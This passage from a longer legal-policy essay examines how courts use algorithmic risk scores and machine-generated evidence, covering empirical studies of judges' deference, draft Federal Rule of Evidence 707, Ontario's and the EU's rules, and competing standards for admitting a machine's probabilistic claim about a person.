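Since 2003, Virginia has given judges a risk score, with a recommendation to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from it. Compared with what the score implied, judges were more lenient towards some groups, including groups defined by age or employment, and gave Black defendants longer sentences. The score's influence also shrank over time. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. That estimate assumes that prisoners, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which cannot be observed for people in prison.

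Studies that compare courts before and after they adopt a tool look more encouraging. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that the odds of incarceration fell to 0.63 times their earlier level, which would lower a 50 percent chance of incarceration to about 39 percent. But the meta-analysis rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias, since courts that adopt a tool often change other things at the same time.

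Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real courtrooms. The trial randomly determined whether the judge in each of 1,891 cases saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before ruling on release. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but they detained people who would have stayed out of trouble, and released people who got into trouble, about as often as judges who did not see it. A follow-up analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no difference in these errors, whether overall, by sex or by race.

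A 70 percent rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence, because a judge who never saw the recommendation might have agreed with it just as often. The trial could also easily have missed a real change of three or four percentage points, since around 30 percent of defendants had the main outcomes and there were roughly 950 cases in each group. It is still evidence against the idea that judges defer to a score as soon as they have one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the whole literature that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

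Judges are sometimes right to override a score. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some predicted better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were more likely to detain people accused of violence against an adult. The less successful ones detained people for having an address in another state, which had little predictive value. Even when scores have an average effect near zero, they can therefore help some judges and mislead others.

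### Would a warning help?

The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* relied on written cautions to keep judges from giving COMPAS too much weight. Pollanen proposes a more specific warning label for violence flags. It would state that such a flag is right about one time in nine, and that detaining nine flagged people would prevent one violent offence. He did not test whether the label would change anyone's decision.

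The experiments by Lin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a label stating how often flags are right would help judges. Participants overestimated violence despite repeated reminders of the base rate, and did much better when they learned the result of each guess. Judges may handle a written figure better than paid volunteers do, and such a label requires less arithmetic than a base rate. But if feedback teaches more than a notice, courts could send judges regular reports on what happened to the people they released. Those reports would show the releases that went wrong but leave out everyone the judge had detained unnecessarily.

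## What do current rules require of machine predictions in court?

Outside researchers calculated most of the error rates for COMPAS and competing tools. The rules of evidence and the stage of the case determine whether a party offering a machine's prediction must produce such figures.

In American federal trials, the main rule is Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony. The party calling an expert must persuade the judge that her knowledge will help the jury, that she has enough facts or data, that her methods are reliable, and that she applied them reliably to the case. If she used software to reach her opinion, the judge examines the software as part of her method.

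The U.S. Supreme Court made judges the gatekeepers for scientific testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Court suggested that they ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. A judge who applied these questions to the testimony of Grigson, one of the psychiatrists in *Barefoot*, would have had to consider the psychiatric profession's own estimate of how often such predictions were wrong.

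Many judges kept treating doubts about an expert's method as a question for the jury. A 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 therefore states explicitly that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets each of the rule's requirements. The rule sets no maximum error rate, and a reliable method can still produce weak evidence. For example, a laboratory may type blood almost perfectly, but a type A result shows only that the defendant is among the 42 percent of people with that type.

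### Output without an expert

Rule 702 clearly applies only when an expert testifies. A police officer might type a driver's details into a program, print the answer and read it to the jury while knowing nothing about how the program works. The defence would then have nobody to question about the program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges, lawyers and academics who draft changes to the federal rules, gives a similar example in which someone who merely "pressed the button" introduces a facial recognition match.

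The other rules offer less protection than one might expect. Rule 902(13) allows a party to authenticate a computer's output with a certificate instead of a witness. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can offer evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but the judge needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the process is accurate. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9), and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* studies how federal courts applied it between 2020 and April 2026.

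The rule against hearsay usually stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them outside court to prove that it was true, but it covers only statements by people. Jeffrey Bellin points out in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. The defence could object if the officer were repeating a neighbour's conclusion.

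Some machine outputs don't need an expert. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, contrasted two uses of Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. If someone feeds the copy into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers who is close to whom, the result is an opinion. By that test, a model's summary of what Rinderknecht's thousands of questions revealed about him would need an expert to vouch for the model, but his typed question about cigarettes would not.

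### Draft Rule 707

The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023 and proposed a new Rule 707 two years later. The rule would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". The committee voted 8–1 to seek public comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026.

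The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover an email or a fax.

In May 2026 the committee considered three rewrites that differed in the expert's role. The first required an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable. The third also required an expert at trial, whom the other side could cross-examine. That would have made the new rule nearly the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the second, which ordinarily requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, thought experts could also give the judge their conclusions in writing.

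The rewrite states the four requirements in full instead of referring to Rule 702. The table applies them to the invented model's estimate that 97 percent of couriers like Diaz knew about the drugs.

| The party must show that the evidence | What the judge might ask about the courier model |
|---|---|
| Will help the jury | Do jurors learn anything from the figure that they could not infer from the drugs and the driver's story? |
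| Is based on sufficient facts or data | Do the records show what earlier drivers knew, or only what juries decided? |
| Comes from reliable principles and methods | Can the model separate drivers who knew from drivers who did not? |
| Reflects a reliable application to this case | Does this driver resemble the drivers in the records? |

A party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, which would give the defence time to find its own expert. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because defendants may not know before trial that they will need to call an expert. The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, and the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, gave distances on Google Maps as an example.

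The committee's definition of artificial intelligence, taken from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This might include a spreadsheet that adds up the PSA's points, since the total is a prediction. The Department of Justice objected that the Department uses a different definition, and that many tools already common in court combine AI with other technology.

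### What would a judge look for?

Much of the draft note accompanying the rule concerns the inference from group to individual. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent "the population involved in the case at hand" and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Suppose 97 percent of couriers at one border crossing know about the drugs, but only 70 percent do at another, where gangs hide packages in commuters' cars. A model trained at the first crossing would be badly wrong at the second, and its developer's own tests would not reveal the error.

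The note also warns against using a system for a purpose its makers did not intend. It suggests asking whether the output can be reproduced, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether the opponent has learned as much about the system's reasoning as a human expert would have to disclose about their own. A developer that invokes trade secrecy, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, would have trouble showing the last two.

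Some systems reach results that nobody can explain. According to the note, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown such a system's method to be reliable. But the party may overcome the problem if an expert explains how the system learned and validation studies show a low error rate.

This is a sensible compromise for a system that identifies faces or voices, because a tester knows the right answers. It is harder to apply to claims about what someone knew, because a study that scores the model against jury verdicts shows only whether it agrees with juries. A model that predicts "knew" for every driver is useless but can still have a low overall error rate. A judge would need the error rate among drivers who did not know, and finding enough of those drivers to test may be the hardest part.

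The exception for other proof raises a similar difficulty. Validation studies can help show that a method works in general, but the fourth requirement concerns this defendant. A study finished years before her arrest cannot show whether she resembles the people in it. Someone, in practice probably an expert, has to make that comparison and answer questions about it.

### Is the rule needed, and would it help?

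Some critics of Rule 707 see no existing problem for it to solve. A submission in a packet of hearing testimony from U.S. Courts (2026) reports that a search of case law, as of January 2026, found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Department of Justice also believes the problem has yet to appear in court. It told the committee that it would prefer no Rule 707, because judges can already require an expert under their general power to manage testimony.

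Owens replied that federal defenders already see such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases. A search of published rulings is weak evidence against these claims, because if no rule clearly forbids an officer from reporting a program's answer, defence lawyers have little reason to object, and without an objection there is usually no ruling.

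The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) shares the rule's aims but argued that the published text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Listing the conditions for doing without an expert could look like an invitation to do so. The committee tried to address this concern in the revised note, where it denies that purpose and adds that the standard will "ordinarily be impossible to meet" without an expert.

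Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asks in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence before a jury when there is no expert to cross-examine. Under the committee's preferred version, an expert might persuade the judge before the trial and never face the jurors, who would see only the output. In its draft note, the committee concedes that the lack of cross-examination "is a concern" and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. Experience with warnings about COMPAS gives little reason to rely on such warnings.

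The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* makes the opposing argument that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and so should have to meet the same test. This seems right as far as it goes. The officer with the printout offers the jury an expert's conclusion, and it would be odd if that conclusion were easier to admit because the officer understood it less than an expert would.

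Bellin would fill the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude what ChatGPT "told" a witness unless an exception applied, as they do when the speaker is a person. The committee doubts that hearsay fits, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But hearsay law also has exceptions for statements that are trustworthy for other reasons, and Bellin thinks this makes it well suited to sorting AI evidence. His approach has a clear advantage for defendants because courts would exclude AI statements by default. Judges would probably still have to ask how often a program is wrong, because they could hardly decide whether its statement was trustworthy without knowing that.

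### Where the drafts stand

The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance Rule 707. The draft had changed so much that it would need a second round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers first. They planned to consider it in the autumn together with another draft rule, 901(c), on deepfakes (convincing fabrications made with AI).

Draft Rule 901(c) could matter to anyone accused on the basis of a chat log, because logs are easy to fake. At present, a witness who recognises an item can usually get it before a jury. Under the draft, a party who claimed that AI had fabricated the item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not genuine. So far there is little evidence that the change is urgent. In a Federal Judicial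 Center survey, 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a deepfake challenge.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future. Such expert opinion strengthens the case for a rule on fabrication but does little to settle how a court should test a prediction openly presented as machine output.

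In December 2026 neither draft is in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Standing Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, which must approve a draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. For now, a federal judge who wants to test a program's answer offered by an officer must use the general rules, such as the one against unfairly prejudicial evidence. State courts have their own rules, though many copy the federal ones.

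### Ontario's draft

Ontario is attempting something similar for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules that the province's Civil Rules Committee, chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers, has submitted to the attorney general. Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026.

When a party acknowledges that an AI system produced its evidence, the judge could require it to identify the system, the training data and the prompts, and to show that the result is valid and reliable. The drafters single out bias in the choice of data and bias against groups that human rights law protects. If a court finds that a party offered AI-generated material without disclosing that AI produced it, the court would presume the material inadmissible.

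Prompts get more attention in Ontario's draft than in the American one. Lauwers gives the example that asking a system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare the worker's lack of productivity. The same could happen if a lawyer asked a model to find signs of anger in a defendant's messages instead of asking what the messages were about. Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, Ontario's draft would not force anyone to disclose them, but a judge could refuse to admit the evidence if they stayed secret. This works well in a civil case, but a criminal defendant would want to see the prompts, since the prosecution may have other evidence and lose little if the judge excludes the model's answer.

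These rules would not apply to the tools that Canadian prisons use to assess people like Jeffrey Ewert. Those tools fall under the statutory duty that the Supreme Court of Canada enforced in his case.

### Where the rules of evidence stop

Courts and parole boards mostly use reoffending scores outside trials, in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Federal Rule of Evidence 1101 exempts bail and sentencing hearings from the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, such as the confidentiality of talks with a lawyer. Rule 702 therefore does not apply at these hearings, and Rule 707 would not either.

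| Federal decision | Do the rules of evidence apply? | What limits the information |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest or search warrant | No | The facts must amount to probable cause |
| Bail | No | Detaining someone as dangerous takes clear and convincing evidence |
| Trial | Yes | Rule 702 and the other rules |
| Sentencing | No | Under the sentencing guidelines, disputed information needs enough signs of reliability to support its "probable accuracy" |
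| Revoking probation or supervised release | No | Basic due process, such as notice and a hearing |

Wisconsin's evidence rules have the same exemption for sentencing, so Loomis had to argue that using COMPAS violated due process. Under the tests in the draft note to Rule 707, most of the facts in the Wisconsin court's written warnings would have been reasons to exclude the scores.

In *Williams v. New York* (1949), a jury convicted a man of murder and recommended life imprisonment, but the judge sentenced him to death after reading a probation report that no witness had defended in court. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that a judge who wants to fit the punishment to the offender needs to know about the offender's whole life, and that the rules of trial evidence would keep out most of that information. Courts therefore relaxed those rules at sentencing to make sentences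 more individualized, which has also made it easier to use scores based on group data.

The reasoning suits an employer's letter better than a score, because the letter contains facts about one person, which that person can dispute. A score also relies on a claim about how thousands of other people behaved, which is the kind of claim Rule 702 is meant to test. A bail hearing may be too short for that test, since the defendant may be in jail until it is finished. That is a reason to examine a tool once, before a court adopts it, rather than in each case. Some decisions never reach a judge. For example, the federal Bureau of Prisons uses a risk tool called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners can apply the credits they have earned towards early release.

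### Europe regulates the tool

The European Union's AI Act controls which AI systems anyone may sell or use, whatever a court later does with the output. Article 5(1)(d) bans the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's traits or behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

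The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and lists facts that cannot justify a prediction on their own, such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, describe a banned practice in which a tax authority selects people for criminal investigation using a profile that includes dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. Under the guidelines, the ban does not in principle cover forecasts about places, such as a map of likely burglaries. So police could use AI to decide which streets to patrol, but not to score a resident's risk of offending based solely on their address.

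An exemption covers AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This comes close to requiring individualized evidence in Thomson's causal sense. Investigators must have a fact that connects the person to a crime, such as a large purchase of ammonium nitrate, before they use the model. Diaz was driving a car containing methamphetamine, so the exemption would probably cover a European version of the courier model.

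The exemption does not limit how much the model may add. An investigator could start with one weak but verifiable fact and get most of her confidence from the profile. Wisconsin's rule that a score must not be determinative has the same weakness.

Scores for reoffending are the hardest to place. Suppose a European parole board used a tool that scored Daniel using his age, his brother's prison record and his two convictions. The tool would be profiling him. His convictions are objective and verifiable, but they are linked to his earlier crimes, not to the one the tool predicts. The exemption also refers to a person's involvement in a crime, which sounds more like an investigation than a parole hearing. Another part of the Act suggests that such tools can be lawful. Its list of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but regulated, includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess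 the risk of offending or reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. The board could argue that its tool belongs on this list because officials also interview Daniel. His lawyer could reply that the interview is part of the board's decision, while the tool's prediction still comes from a profile alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union will decide if someone brings the case.

Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the place where people will use the system. They must also document how each system works, keep logs, test its accuracy and design it so that a person can oversee it. People can demand an explanation of such a system's role in any decision that relies on it and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Together, these duties address most of Loomis's and Ewert's complaints, and they apply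 to developers and authorities before anyone sues.

The EU AI Act's requirements for tools of this kind have been slow to take effect. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make most systems already in use comply. On this timetable, a risk tool that the Act doesn't ban can operate for years before its developer has to show that it works for the people it scores.

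## What standard should a machine's claim about a person have to meet?

Legal scholars and judges have proposed several standards that could fill the gaps in current rules. This section compares them using a hypothetical system that assigns each of 1,000 people a 95 percent probability of having a particular intent. The system is well calibrated, so it is right about roughly 950 people and wrong about the other 50 or so.

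### One figure at four stages

The cost of a mistake depends on what officials do with the figure.

| Stage | The system's claim | What happens to the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Police stop | 95 percent chance that this car is carrying drugs | Officers search their cars and find nothing |
| Bail hearing | 95 percent chance of an arrest for violence if released | They wait for trial in jail, though they would have caused no trouble |
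| Verdict | 95 percent chance that the driver knew about the drugs | A court convicts them of a crime they did not commit |
| Sentence | 95 percent chance of reoffending | They spend extra time in prison because of crimes they would not have committed |

No tool that courts use now comes close to 95 percent for violence.

The police would soon find out whether the figure was right, because each search shows whether the car held drugs. Jailing or convicting someone provides no such check, so calibration is easiest to prove at the stop, where a mistake does the least harm.

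A probability can also be accurate for everyone charged but wrong for those who go to trial. Suppose prosecutors charge 1,000 drivers, and each has a 95 percent chance of having known about the drugs. If 900 of the 950 guilty drivers plead guilty and none of the innocent ones do, 100 drivers go to trial, and 50 of them are innocent. Jurors who rely on the 95 percent figure would overestimate the chance that a driver on trial knew about the drugs, which is now 50 percent.

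### A threshold with proven calibration

Legal probabilists would let a court act on a probability from any source once it passes a threshold. On their calculation, 95 percent is enough for a conviction if convicting an innocent person is no more than 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would convict all 1,000 drivers, while someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad would need a probability of 99 percent and would acquit them all. A threshold is attractive because it makes a court state how many innocent people it is prepared to convict, which a juror who feels sure never has to do.

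The objection to relying on calibration is that it is a guarantee about a group, not about any one person in it. An equally accurate model might give some of the same people a different probability, such as 60 percent, and the plea example shows how easily a tested figure can stop being accurate for the people a court sees. Calibration would have to be tested on the same kind of defendant, in the same place and at the same stage of a case, and someone would have to repeat the test over time.

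Even then, calibration would not show that the figure improves decisions. It bears only on the first of three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it.

### The strength of the evidence instead of the answer

An expert could report a likelihood ratio and leave the conclusion to the court. Some DNA software already produces such ratios.

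A likelihood ratio shows how much the evidence about a particular person changed the odds, which a probability of 95 percent alone does not. Suppose that 20 percent of drivers caught with drugs at one crossing know about them. A system that gives one driver a 95 percent probability of knowing has raised the odds from 1:4 to 19:1, a likelihood ratio of 76. If 94 percent of drivers there know, the odds were already about 16:1, and the ratio is only about 1.2. The 95 percent then comes almost entirely from the base rate, and the system has found hardly anything that sets this driver apart.

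The likelihood ratio must also be for the claim the court is deciding. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives a burglary example in which 1 percent of the population is assumed to have a prior conviction. A prior conviction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 / 0.01 = 74 for the claim that someone committed some burglary, but 0.40 / 0.01 = 40 for the claim that they committed the particular burglary. An expert who reported 74 at a burglary trial would make the evidence seem nearly twice as strong as it is.

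A developer's choices can also affect a machine's output. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth describes a DNA program whose creator chose to treat any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. She thinks developers should not make such choices alone and suggests that a public committee could set the limits.

Likelihood ratios suit a trial because jurors have other evidence to combine them with, although jurors may mistake the ratio for the odds that the driver knew. They are less useful at a bail hearing, where the judge needs to know how likely violence is. Somebody has to supply a base rate to work that out from a likelihood ratio, and the volunteers Lin and colleagues tested handled base rates badly.

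### An explanation that has to beat its rivals

Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagined a "Contraband Detector" that identifies homes likely to contain illegal weapons. It uses more than 100 variables, gives no reasons and is right 80 percent of the time. When police ask a judge for a warrant to search an apartment, they can offer only the tool's track record. Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse because the police should have to explain why the facts suggest a crime, and their explanation should be better than the most plausible innocent account the resident could give.

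An explanation can be plausible without being probable. Suppose Evan, a lanky 18-year-old with heart palpitations, reads about Marfan's syndrome, a rare tissue disorder that would explain both his build and his palpitations. He probably doesn't have it, but he has good reason to call a doctor. Now suppose that 80 percent of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity turn out to be making drugs. Drug production is then probable in any such home, even though nobody has considered the innocent explanations for a particular home's usage.

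The best argument for this standard concerns facts that predict well but that courts should treat with caution. Without an explanation, a judge could not know whether the detector relied heavily on race, religion or political membership. In *Virginia v. Black*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a provision that allowed a burning cross alone to serve as initial evidence of an intent to intimidate. Brennan-Marquez points out that cross-burning tends to show that intent but can also be protected expression at a rally. A model that infers intent from what people post online could make the same kind of inference without anyone noticing.

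Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, replied that the detector is magical, unlike any real system. With a real one, engineers can say where the training data came from, and testers can vary one input at a time and see how the output changes. He also argued that a good model already accounts for innocent explanations. If innocent explanations were common among homes with high electricity use, fewer of those homes would be making drugs, and the predicted probability would be lower.

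That works only for explanations in the data. Suppose a potter runs a large kiln at home, and the records do not mention kilns. The 80 percent figure is an average over potters and drug makers, and the potter gets a chance to correct it only if the police must disclose that they relied on electricity use.

Selbst also complained that Brennan-Marquez never specified what kind of explanation would do. This problem is more serious now that a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, whether or not the explanation describes what produced it. One remedy is to test the explanation. If the police say that electricity use was decisive, the defence can rerun the model with normal use and check whether the probability falls.

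A good lawyer would still be an advantage if another model compared the rival accounts. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026) describes research by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who found that the quality of the arguments significantly influenced how language models decided difficult legal questions.

### Evidence that would stand without the score

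A stricter rule would let a court act only if other evidence about the person or event would justify the decision on its own. Berman (2020) writes in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* that courts have consistently found human-generated evidence of statistical likelihood not individualized enough to meet even the most permissive legal standards. Berman argues that lawyers must reconsider that position because AI makes more accurate predictions.

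Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 drivers a 95 percent probability of guilt, and 950 of them are guilty. A court that convicted on the score alone would convict 50 innocent people. Now suppose police can find independent evidence, such as a message arranging the delivery, against 80 percent of the guilty drivers and 2 percent of the innocent ones. A court that also required this evidence would convict 760 guilty drivers and one innocent one, and 190 guilty drivers would go free. The evidence has to be independent because a message the system already used to calculate the score cannot also confirm it.

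The rule makes the score unnecessary for the verdict, and many people would consider this the rule's main virtue. The rule is harder to accept at a bail hearing, where the independent evidence would have to be something like a threat against a witness. A judge would release everyone with a 95 percent score who had made no such threat, even though nearly all of them would be arrested for violence under the example's assumptions.

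*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a different standard, the "Counterfactual Independence Principle", under which evidence is objectionable if its value depends on unjust social conditions. DNA and video footage are acceptable because their link to the crime does not depend on such conditions. A criminal record might not be acceptable if past offenders reoffend because injustice keeps exposing them to pressures that cause crime. The principle explains why an accurate forecast can still seem unfair, but to apply it a court would need to know why a record predicts crime, and the reasons may differ between defendants. Excluding records would also remove most of the information current risk tools use, and judges would have to rely on impressions that may depend on the same injustice.

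### Letting the defence test the system

Andrea Roth compares a machine to a witness whose credibility a jury has to judge. The machine's errors can come from its design, its inputs or its analysis, so questioning an operator who only reads out its answer does not really test the machine.

She proposes that the defence have access to the system before trial so that it can enter its own assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. The developer should disclose the source code where a proper challenge requires it. The prosecution should also disclose earlier runs on the same evidence under other settings, so that it cannot present only the most damaging result. Diaz's lawyer could have used such access to remove the second phone from the courier model's inputs. If the model's estimate fell from 95 to 60 percent, the jury would learn how much the estimate depended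 on an ordinary fact about a traveller.

Roth opposes a general ban on complex or secret systems because it would exclude useful and fairly accurate ones such as Google Earth. But she doubts that validation studies are enough. Developers often test under ideal conditions, while laboratories use DNA software on mixtures too degraded for people to interpret.

Some judges have called confronting a machine impossible or impractical. Welton (2024) responds by identifying which forms of confrontation would be most useful for which kinds of machine. But when Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicts sentences, they described the experiment as "in some regards" a failure. Predicting a sentence differs from testing the prosecution's evidence, but the result is a reason to doubt that access alone will help overworked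 lawyers. Independent audits could do some of the testing for them, although *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) identifies a gap between auditing standards and practice for DNA-mixture software.

### A human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation does not apply to criminal investigations. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) sees American law moving in the same direction and reads *Loomis* as requiring a human judge, since a score may not be the determinative factor.

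The best argument for having a human decide is that some decisions are moral judgments, not predictions. A model can estimate the chance that police will arrest Daniel, but how much risk a town should accept so that he can go home is a moral question. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and may never be. They also admit that people often review an algorithm's output badly.

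If a judge overrides 100 of the 1,000 scores and picks them at random, she helps about five of the 50 people whom the system got wrong and changes the outcome for about 95 whom it got right. Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent found in 2018 that when probation officers overrode a risk tool, its overall accuracy fell. Some of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a court would need to know whether its own judge does too.

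A right to appeal to a human may not help either. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to grades that were correctly low. If human reviewers raise those grades, the total number of errors goes up.

Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision, but he would keep machines away from ethically charged judgments and from outcomes that nobody can measure. Elsewhere he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises this as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. On Huq's view, a machine could forecast conduct for a bail hearing, but the limits he sets would keep it out of many trials, including those that depend on what a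 driver knew.

### No scores where liberty is at stake

On 28 November 2026, DY Chandrachud, a former chief justice of India, proposed five tests for AI in courtrooms, according to Jha's *Bail can't be based on probability scores*. Under these tests, judges must keep control of decisions, courts must not use AI probability scores to decide bail or other matters of personal liberty, litigants must know when a court uses AI in their case, the technology must reach people without digital access, and courts must protect sensitive data. He said that a tool that fails any of them does not belong in the courtroom.

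A ban is easy to apply because courts don't have to decide whether a score was "determinative", and defendants don't have to hire experts to attack it. But a judge at a bail hearing still has to predict what the defendant will do. If a judge detains 1,000 people without the score and is right about 80 percent of them, she jails 200 people needlessly, instead of 50 with it. None of the five tests, as Jha reports them, concerns how often the tool or the judge is wrong.

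The table shows what each standard would allow an official to do with the 95 percent figure.

| Standard | Police stop | Bail hearing | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | Search | Detain | Convict, if the threshold is no higher than 95 percent | Count the risk where the law allows it |
| Likelihood ratio | Weigh it with other facts | Use it only with a base rate | Weigh it with other evidence | Use it only with a base rate |
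| Tested explanation | Search if the explanation beats the innocent account | Detain on the same condition | Convict only if the explanation also meets the criminal standard | Count the risk if the reasons survive challenge |
| Independent evidence | Search only if other facts justify it | Detain only on evidence such as a threat | Convict only on the other evidence | Base the sentence on the crime and other proven facts |
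| Defence access | Search, if outsiders tested the tool beforehand | Use it, if outsiders tested the tool beforehand | Use it after the defence has tested it | Use it after the defence has tested it |
| Human decision | An officer decides | A judge decides | A jury or judge decides | A judge decides |
| Ban on scores | No search, if a stop counts as a matter of liberty | No use | No use | No use |

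Requiring defence access and a human decision does not limit how much the verdict relies on the score. A jury could hear a thorough challenge to the score, decide for itself and still convict all 50 innocent drivers.

### How often is human evidence wrong?

Courts already accept evidence that is much worse than 95 percent accurate. Brennan-Marquez cites a federal judge's 2013 finding that only 6 percent of New York's street stops led to an arrest. At that rate, 940 of every 1,000 stops would end without an arrest, compared with 50 fruitless searches under the invented system. The judge also found that 36 percent of the officers' reports did not identify a suspected crime. The psychiatric profession itself estimated that predictions like those in *Barefoot* were wrong more often than right.

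Other human evidence is more accurate. In a 2011 experiment by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 percent of comparisons between prints from different people. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4.1 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent, close to the invented system's 5 percent.

The comparison with death sentences slightly favors juries. The 4.1 percent is an average over strong and weak cases, while the 5 percent applies to people who score exactly 95. A court that convicted everyone who scored 95 or higher would also convict people who scored 99, so its average error rate would be below 5 percent.

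For most witnesses, nobody has a comparable figure, so a machine with a published error rate can look less trustworthy than they do.

### Would near-perfect accuracy remove the objection?

Suppose the system improves until it is right 999 times in 1,000, and its one error is a wrongful conviction. If juries wrongly convict 40 people in every 1,000, a country that insists on juries convicts 39 more innocent people for every 1,000. Brennan-Marquez accepts that machines might one day match or outperform human judges if the only aim were to reduce errors, but he argues that judging also requires prudence, the ability to balance accuracy against other values. That is a weak justification for convicting 39 more innocent people. A court could partly address this problem by letting defendants use the system to show that they are probably innocent, without letting prosecutors use it to prove guilt.

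For a claim about a past act, near-perfect accuracy would probably require a different kind of evidence. A system could hardly reach 99.9 percent accuracy from a driver's age, neighbourhood and record, because many innocent people share them. It would need messages, movements and other traces that would have been different if the driver had not known about the drugs. Such evidence would satisfy most theories of individualized evidence and preserve people's incentive to obey the law. The objection to bare statistics would then lose most of its force, much as it has in DNA cases.

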